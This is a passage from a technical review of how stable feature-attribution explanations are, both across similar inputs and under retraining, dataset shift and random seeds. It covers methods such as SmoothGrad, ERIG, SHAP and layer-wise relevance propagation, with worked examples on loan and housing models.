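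Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings of SHAP with those of nuSHAP, their tool for computing the corrected scores, on eleven datasets. They measured agreement on the top five features using rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5. The mean overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They report essentially no correlation between the tools. That is too strong for the iris data, but the overlap was 0.21 or less on six of the datasets. The disagreement confirms that the two scores measure different things in practice, but it can't show which ranking a given user needs.

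### Averaging noisy gradients

SmoothGrad, from 2017, is the standard way to stabilise a gradient explanation. It averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Myana and colleagues note that, for a continuous network, the exact average is the gradient of a smoothed network. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different function from the original network.

If the model has jumps, the average gradient may not describe the smoothed model either. For a loan applicant with a debt of 30,000, the limit drops from 50,000 to 40,000 when income crosses the threshold. At the threshold, with noise of standard deviation 1,000, SmoothGrad gives income a slope of +0.5, because it averages the gradients on either side, which are 1 and 0, and neither reflects the drop. The averaged model does include the drop, so its slope is −3.5.

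Myana and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on six image classifiers, with 50 noisy copies per image, and measured faithfulness in three ways. Insertion reveals pixels in order of attribution and records how fast the model's confidence rises (a higher score is better). Deletion removes pixels in the same order and records how fast confidence falls (a lower score is better). The third measure restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image and tracks the model's accuracy. SmoothGrad was more stable than integrated gradients on every network, with a max-sensitivity 5 to 17 times lower, but it had the worst insertion score of all the methods tested.

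Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from a baseline and SmoothGrad does not, so their attributions are on different scales, and this comparison is not clear evidence of the trade-off in Tan and Tian's title. By relative input stability, which corrects for scale, SmoothGrad was more stable on only four of the six networks. To measure the effect of averaging, SmoothGrad should be compared with the plain gradient, which the experiment leaves out.

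A second test in the same paper uses synthetic pictures of birds assembled from labelled parts. It deletes one part at a time and compares the drop in the model's score with the importance that each method gives the part. SmoothGrad had the best result on two of three networks (0.78 on one, against 0.65 for integrated gradients). Yeh and colleagues likewise found that smoothing lowered the infidelity of gradients on handwritten digits. Both tests make large changes to the image. Averaging discards the exact slope at the instance but may better describe the model's behaviour further away.

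### Regularising the weights

Entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG), the method that Myana and colleagues propose, works on the original model's outputs and gradients, without a smoothed substitute. At each step from the baseline to the instance, it divides the change in output among the features with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where g_i is the slope for feature i and the temperature τ sets how evenly the weights spread. These are the most even weights, in the sense of maximum entropy, that still keep the average squared slope above a chosen level. Raising τ makes them less sensitive to changes in the gradient. The part of the stability bound that comes from shifting weights shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

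An explanation computed from the original model can still misreport it. For example, the model f = 2x₁ − x₂ ignores a third feature, x₃. Its output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0, 0) to 1 at an instance of (1, 1, 1). An earlier method, IDGI, weights each feature in proportion to its squared slope.

| Attribution to | Feature 1 (slope 2) | Feature 2 (slope −1) | Feature 3 (slope 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
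| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| ERIG, τ = 30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Every row adds up to 1, so all five explanations are complete. But ERIG gives credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, and both ERIG and IDGI give positive credit to a feature that lowers the output. As τ grows, the attributions approach the equal split, which is very stable but uninformative.

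Myana and colleagues choose τ = 3 for images because faithfulness is best around that value, and stability has already improved sharply by then. They also warn that stability and low noise do not guarantee faithfulness. Their figures for two of the networks compare the methods on stability and faithfulness.

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
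|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| ResNet101, SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ResNet101, IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ResNet101, ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.00009 | 1.07 |
| ViT-Base, integrated gradients | 0.535 | 0.649 | 0.468 | 20.6 |
| ViT-Base, SmoothGrad | 0.367 | 0.798 | 0.045 | 12.5 |
| ViT-Base, IDGI | 0.692 | 0.494 | 0.009 | 15.9 |
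| ViT-Base, ERIG | 0.693 | 0.490 | 0.0003 | 4.95 |

ERIG is far more stable than IDGI, with no apparent loss of faithfulness. Part of its gain in max-sensitivity comes from scale. On ResNet101, ERIG beats IDGI by a factor of 116 on max-sensitivity but by about 17 on relative input stability. On ViT-Base, the factors are 31 and 3.

The faithfulness scores also could not detect the main drawback. Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, as Myana and colleagues point out. In the small example, ERIG ranks the features identically at τ = 3 and τ = 30, so both would get the same score, even though the attributions at τ = 30 are almost equal. An equal split over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image would have a max-sensitivity of 0.00009 if the output changed by about 0.03. ERIG's very low figures on ResNet101 may therefore be partly due to its attributions being small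 and nearly equal.

The bird pictures provide some evidence in ERIG's favour. One of the tests penalises methods that mark parts as important when deleting them changes the model's score by less than 5%, and ERIG did best on this test for all three networks. However, a part counts as important only if its share of the attribution exceeds a threshold, which the procedure tunes for each method, so a method can give a little credit to every part the model ignores without being penalised.

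Myana and colleagues also tried a version that restores each slope's sign. In the small example, it gives 0.61, −0.23 and 0. The signs are right and the third feature correctly gets no importance, but the values now sum to 0.39, so the explanation is no longer complete. On ResNet101, this version had a max-sensitivity almost 50 times higher, and its insertion score fell from 0.489 to 0.311. They attribute this to pixels whose influence changes direction along the path, because the positive and negative contributions cancel out even though the model responds to those pixels. Restoring the signs can therefore improve one aspect of faithfulness and worsen another.

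*MeTFA*, a procedure for stabilising the output of existing explanation methods, also has mixed results. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that MeTFA slightly worsened insertion and deletion scores for two image methods, RISE and ScoreCAM, but greatly improved "robust" versions of the faithfulness metrics. The same paper proposes those robust versions, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a gain on an independent test.

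### Changing the model instead

Training the model itself to have stable explanations avoids the substitution. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) does this with a method called R2ET, and measures how many of the top eight features remain in the top eight after an attack on the explanation. The figures below are for an income dataset.

| Top features that survive | Ordinary training | R2ET |
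|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 87.6% | 92.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.8% | 54.0% |

The retrained model's explanations are more stable for two methods but much less stable for integrated gradients, so a user has to know in advance which explanation method they will use.

A plain gradient still gives the retrained model's true slopes, but it doesn't explain the firm's decisions if the firm keeps using the old model to make them. The lender could replace its threshold with a gradual change from income to debt between, say, 45,000 and 55,000. The two applicants would then get nearly the same explanation, and it would be correct for both, but the lender would offer other applicants in that range different loans than under the threshold.

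## Do explanations stay the same when the training data change?

Lenders also retrain their models as new records arrive, which can unintentionally change the reasons for their decisions. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender rejects mainly because of a low salary. The applicant finds better-paid work, but by then the lender has retrained its model and the main reason for the rejection is the credit score, so the higher salary may no longer help.

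An explanation is stable under retraining if it changes little when the training set changes and the instance stays the same. This definition applies algorithmic stability directly to explanations. In Honegger's axiom, by contrast, the model stays fixed and the instance changes. Meyer and colleagues use "stability" for changes in the model and "robustness" for changes in the instance.

### Copied features

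Explanations can change even when predictions don't. Suppose the house records list floor area in both square metres and square feet, and the firm standardises both features, so that x₁ = x₂ for every house. A linear model with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) then make the same predictions, but their gradients attribute those predictions entirely to x₁ in the first model and entirely to x₂ in the second.

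A contrived learning algorithm might return the weights (1, 0) whenever the training set has an even number of examples and (0, 1) whenever it has an odd number. Removing any one example reverses every explanation but changes no prediction for any house, so the algorithm's uniform stability β is 0, the best possible value. Features that are exact copies of each other are rare in practice, but strongly correlated features, such as the three area features in the Seattle data, are common, and the data do little to determine how the weight should be divided among them.

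Whether SHAP gives the two models the same explanation depends on how it treats absent features. For a house with x₁ = x₂ = 2, setting absent features to 0 gives (2, 0) for the first model and (0, 2) for the second. If SHAP instead draws absent features from their distribution given the present ones, both models get (1, 1), because the value of either copy determines the value of the other.

This version of SHAP evaluates the model only on realistic instances. If retraining changes no prediction on those instances by more than η, and the feature distribution stays the same, no SHAP value can change by more than 2η. When the loss is the absolute error and any label is possible, η is at most β, so a stable algorithm does give stable explanations with this one method. The drawback is that the method gives half the credit to a feature with a weight of zero.

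### A bound on the weights

For regularised linear models, there is a bound on the explanation itself, because the penalty limits how far the weights can move. Suppose the algorithm minimises

$$J_S(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(w\cdot x_j,\, y_j) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the loss is convex and changes by at most σ per unit of change in the prediction, and no instance is longer than κ. Let w be the solution for the full training set and w′ the solution without the i-th example's loss (still dividing by m). Because of the penalty, each objective rises by at least λ times the squared distance from its own minimum:

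$$J_S(w') \ge J_S(w) + \lambda\lVert w'-w\rVert^2, \qquad J_{S\setminus i}(w) \ge J_{S\setminus i}(w') + \lambda\lVert w'-w\rVert^2.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except the loss on the i-th example:

$$2\lambda\lVert w'-w\rVert^2 \le \frac{1}{m}\bigl[\ell(w'\cdot x_i, y_i) - \ell(w\cdot x_i, y_i)\bigr] \le \frac{\sigma\kappa}{m}\lVert w'-w\rVert.$$

Dividing by 2λ‖w′ − w‖ gives

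$$\lVert w'-w\rVert \le \frac{\sigma\kappa}{2\lambda m}.$$

The prediction for any instance therefore changes by at most κ times this amount, and the loss changes by at most σκ times this amount, which is σ²κ²/(2λm). Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the same bound on β. For σ = 1, the chapter *Algorithmic Stability* gives a bound twice as large because its penalty multiplies the squared norm by λ/2 instead of λ.

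The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so the same limit applies to the gradient explanation. With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, removing one example changes the explanation by at most 0.0001. The weight vector's length is at most σκ/(2λ), so removing one of m examples can change the vector by at most 1/m of its maximum length. A heavier penalty lowers both limits in the same proportion, so part of any gain in absolute stability may reflect smaller weights.

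Ridge regression does make the weights of the copied features more stable. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions, so the penalty determines how the sum is divided. The squared penalty is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so ridge regression splits the weight equally whatever the training set. It also shrinks the weights slightly. If the label equals the standardised floor area and λ is 0.01, each weight is 0.498. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both divisions, so it doesn't favour an equal split. When two features are nearly identical, a single training example can therefore determine which of them gets the weight with the lasso.

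Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof also covers kernel methods, which fit nonlinear functions. It bounds the change in the whole fitted function, so with a Gaussian kernel of width s, no prediction changes by more than σ/(2λm) and no gradient by more than σ/(2λms). A narrow kernel therefore gives a weaker guarantee for gradients than for predictions. Each SHAP value computed with fixed replacements changes by at most σ/(λm), because the bound on predictions also holds at masked instances.

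None of this extends to ordinary neural networks. Their training objective is not convex and can have many minima, so researchers have measured the effect of retraining instead.

### Leaving out a fifth of the images

Thomas Fel and colleagues designed two such measures in *How Good is your Explanation?*. They divide a set of images into five folds and train five networks, each on four of the folds. For an image in the first fold, they compare the explanation from the network that was not trained on it with the explanations from the four networks that were. The distance between two explanations is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation across pixels.

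They then group the distances by whether both networks classified the image correctly or only one did. They discard an image's comparison if both were wrong.

Mean generalisability (MeGe) uses only the first group. If δ̄ is the average distance in that group, then

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1+\bar\delta},$$

so a score of 1 means that leaving the image out never changed the ranking of its pixels.

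Relative consistency (ReCo) uses both groups. Fel and colleagues argue that one explanation cannot account for two contradictory predictions, so explanations should be further apart when the networks disagree. They look for the threshold γ that best separates the groups:

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma \bigl[\text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\bigr].$$

The first rate describes how well distances up to γ match the pairs in which both networks were right, and the second describes how well larger distances match the pairs in which one was wrong. A score of 1 means that γ separates the two groups perfectly. A method that ranked the pixels in the same order for every image and network would have a perfect MeGe, but it would fail on ReCo because no threshold could separate its distances.

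The requirement behind ReCo, that explanations differ when two networks predict different labels, is too strong when the networks' probabilities are close. If one network gives "panda" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, they can disagree about the label while relying on almost the same evidence, so similar explanations would be correct.

The distance formula also has a flaw. It uses the absolute value of the rank correlation, so it treats a completely reversed ranking as identical to the original. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the copied features have a rank correlation of −1, so their distance is 0, and the measure would miss this simplest case of instability. Exact reversals are unlikely with thousands of pixels.

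The distance can never exceed 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5. Several published scores are lower, including 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. The calculations must have differed from the printed definitions, so it is safer to use the scores only to compare methods.

The rates in ReCo's printed formula are also unusual because they divide by the number of distances on each side of the threshold instead of the size of each group. Suppose 90 pairs agree and 10 disagree, and the largest distance belongs to a disagreeing pair. A threshold just below that distance gives rates of 90/99 and 1, so the score is at least 90/99, or about 0.91, even if agreeing and disagreeing pairs are thoroughly mixed among the other 99 distances. The low scores in the experiments suggest that the code used the ordinary rates.

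Fel and colleagues compared seven explanation methods and a random control on 50 ImageNet classes, CIFAR-10, EuroSAT satellite photographs and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing. To check the measures, they damaged the networks by adding noise to the weights of up to 30% of the layers, or by mislabelling up to 30% of the training images. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. Fidelity, the correlation between a group of pixels' attributions and the drop in output when those pixels are removed, barely changed. This is reasonable because an explanation can describe a bad network accurately.

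On ImageNet, RISE and Grad-CAM (which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer) had the best fidelity scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports a ReCo of 0.59 for RISE and 0.35 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.02 for SmoothGrad. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10, including networks constrained to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

| CIFAR-10 | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
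|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute value) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Fel and colleagues point out that gradient times input and integrated gradients have an advantage on MeGe. Both methods multiply by the image, which is the same for every network, so part of the explanation cannot change.

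The 1-Lipschitz networks had higher ReCo and MeGe scores for six of the seven methods, all except Grad-CAM++. All the networks had accuracies within about four points of 78%. The improvement is large, but the constraint may not be the whole cause, because the 1-Lipschitz network had three convolutional layers and the ordinary one was a ResNet-18, which is much deeper. Training the small network without the constraint would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture.

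The procedure also tests a much larger change than the single-example change considered in algorithmic stability. Any two of the five networks share three of their four training folds, so a quarter of each training set is different. For the regularised linear model, the same proof then gives a bound of σκ/(4λ) on how far the weights can move, which is half their maximum length, regardless of the number of examples. A method can therefore look unstable in this experiment and still be stable when one example changes.

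### Explanations after a shift in the data

Meyer and colleagues study data that change systematically, as when new records arrive from later years. They prove a bound for gradient explanations in two steps. The first limits how far the network's parameters θ move:

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\, d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C.$$

L is the first model's Lipschitz constant, γ is the weight decay (a penalty on squared parameters, like λ above), and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The distance d between the two datasets is computed by pairing their examples so that the total distance between the features of paired examples is as small as possible. The second step limits how much the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a network with one hidden layer, this limit grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the units.

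The bound makes the demanding assumptions that training reaches a unique minimum and that the loss is approximately quadratic around it. Because d compares only features, it is also zero when half the records get new labels but no features change, even though the new labels could transform the model. Meyer and colleagues present the bound as a way to predict which choices help, not as a tight numerical estimate.

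To test those predictions, the researchers trained networks with five layers of 50 units on three datasets: life expectancy by country from the World Health Organization (WHO), home-equity credit applications (HELOC) and incomes. They shifted the credit and income data by adding random noise to the features. For the WHO data, the original training set ended before 2012 and the shifted one included later years. They kept the initial weights the same, so only the data differed.

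Both predictions held on the WHO data. Without weight decay, retraining changed the gradient by 0.295 on average. The change fell to 0.150 with a weight decay of 0.001 and to 0.003 with a decay of 0.01. Replacing ReLU units with softplus units reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.076 at the smoothest setting tested.

The fall from 0.150 to 0.003 probably overstates the benefit, because weight decay also shrinks the gradients, and the parameters still moved about half as far as before. However, on HELOC, heavier weight decay also preserved more of the top five features, which a change of scale cannot explain.

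The table shows how the three most important features changed after retraining, with ReLU units and a weight decay of 0.001. "Shared" is the average proportion of these features that stayed in the top three with the same sign. "All three" is the proportion of instances that kept the same three features and signs.

| | WHO, shared | WHO, all three | HELOC, shared | HELOC, all three | Income, shared | Income, all three |
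|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

With SHAP, fewer than one credit applicant in five would have kept the same three reasons. Explanations for the income data look much more stable, partly because that dataset has only six features. Two random sets of three features share half their features on average when drawn from six, compared with 13% when drawn from the 23 in HELOC.

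SmoothGrad is by far the most stable method in this table. In the image experiments, it had low scores on the ImageNet networks (0.36 for MeGe and 0.02 for ReCo) but the highest ReCo of all the methods on the 1-Lipschitz networks. The low ImageNet scores don't contradict the table, because the tests used different data, networks, sizes of change and ways of comparing explanations. SmoothGrad's averaging may also give many applicants the same three features, which would make the lists stable but less informative.

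Meyer and colleagues recommend smooth units and the heaviest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy. They also recommend continuing to train the old model instead of starting again. On the WHO data, this reduced the change in the parameters from 3.50 to 1.53, but the change in the gradients fell only from 0.150 to 0.122. Continued training keeps explanations stable partly because it keeps the old model's arbitrary choices. If the old model has weights (1, 0) on the copied features and already fits the new data, training without a penalty leaves them at (1, 0). Users see a stable explanation, but training from scratch could have produced (0, 1).

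### Two hundred random seeds

Explanations can also change when the data stay the same. Training a neural network involves random choices, which a number called the seed controls. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They trained it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the seed each time. The seed determined the starting weights of the final classification layers, the order of the articles and which units the training procedure temporarily switched off.

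Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The best 100 models all scored at least 95.4%, and the researchers treated them as equivalent because the difference between the best and the worst was not statistically significant. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the models' classifications of two short news texts, which all the models had classified alike. This method traces the output back through the network and gives each word a relevance score.

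The average correlation between explanations from different models was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. In one example, two seeds produced models that relied mainly on punctuation, conjunctions and opening words. The model from a third seed emphasised the parties, the government and the European Union. A reader who saw only the third explanation would probably find it convincing, although that model was no more accurate than the other two.

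A logistic regression on nineteen linguistic features gave the same explanation with every random seed, because its training has a single solution. This simpler model was less accurate, at 88.9%. The comparison did not test whether its explanation would stay the same if the training articles changed.

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, looked for a better way to summarise this variation. They had previously divided the variance across words of their average relevance (the signal) by the average variance across seeds (the noise). That ratio can miss a change in the pattern of an explanation. Suppose two models give four words the relevances (5, 4, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1, 0), and so rank the words identically. Two other models give (3, 4, 1, 2) and (5, 2, 3, 0), which rank them differently. Both pairs have the same signal-to-noise ratio, because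 the average is (4, 3, 2, 1) in each and every word varies by the same amount.

They therefore correlate each explanation with the average explanation from other seeds. In the first pair above, both correlations are 1, and in the second they are 0.60 and 0.87. This measure has the opposite weakness, since it does not change if one model gives every word a higher score. They suggest using the correlation for broad comparisons, along with box plots that show how much each word's relevance varies.

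These correlations are higher than those between individual models because averaging removes much of the noise, so the two kinds of correlation are not comparable. If every pair of explanations had a correlation of 0.15, each explanation would have a correlation of about 0.38 with the average of 90 others.

The new experiment again used the 100 best of 200 seeds. One version trained the whole network, and the other froze the language model and trained only the classification layers. The frozen version gave much more stable explanations. For a text of 51 words, the researchers kept only the seven most relevant words in each explanation. Across the 100 seeds, the frozen models' explanations contained only ten different words, while the fully trained models' explanations contained most of the words in the text. Extending the explanations beyond seven words did not make those of the frozen models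 more similar. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert expected the frozen version to be more stable because training changes far fewer of its weights.

Like smoothing, averaging explanations over seeds may give a result that does not describe the model in use. With the copied features, averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for either model. If a firm uses both models and averages their predictions, however, (0.5, 0.5) is the exact gradient of the combined model. SHAP values also average in this way, but relevance propagation is not guaranteed to do so in general.

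### One kind of stability without the other

Stability under retraining and explanation stability are independent, even for a single explanation method. The table uses the gradient in each case.

| | Similar instances, same model | Same instance, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model without a penalty, copied features | Identical explanations | (1, 0) can become (0, 1) |
| Loan model with a threshold at 50,000 | (1, 0) becomes (0, −1) at the threshold | Identical, if every retrained model reproduces the lender's rule |
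| Ridge regression | Identical explanations | Change of at most σκ/(2λm) per example removed |

The linear model passes any test that compares neighbouring houses, because its gradient is the same everywhere. Such a test cannot show that another training run would have assigned the importance to the other copy. The loan model has the opposite problem, because an applicant's explanation stays the same when the model is retrained but changes if the applicant gets a small raise.

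An applicant who acts on an explanation needs both properties. Suppose the features change from x to x′ while the lender retrains, and write e and e′ for the explanations that the old and new models give. Then

$$\lVert e'(x') - e(x)\rVert \le \lVert e'(x') - e'(x)\rVert + \lVert e'(x) - e(x)\rVert.$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the applicant's own change under the new model, and the second is the effect of retraining. Before releasing a new model, a lender could estimate the second term by explaining past applications with both versions, and could warn applicants whose main reason has changed.
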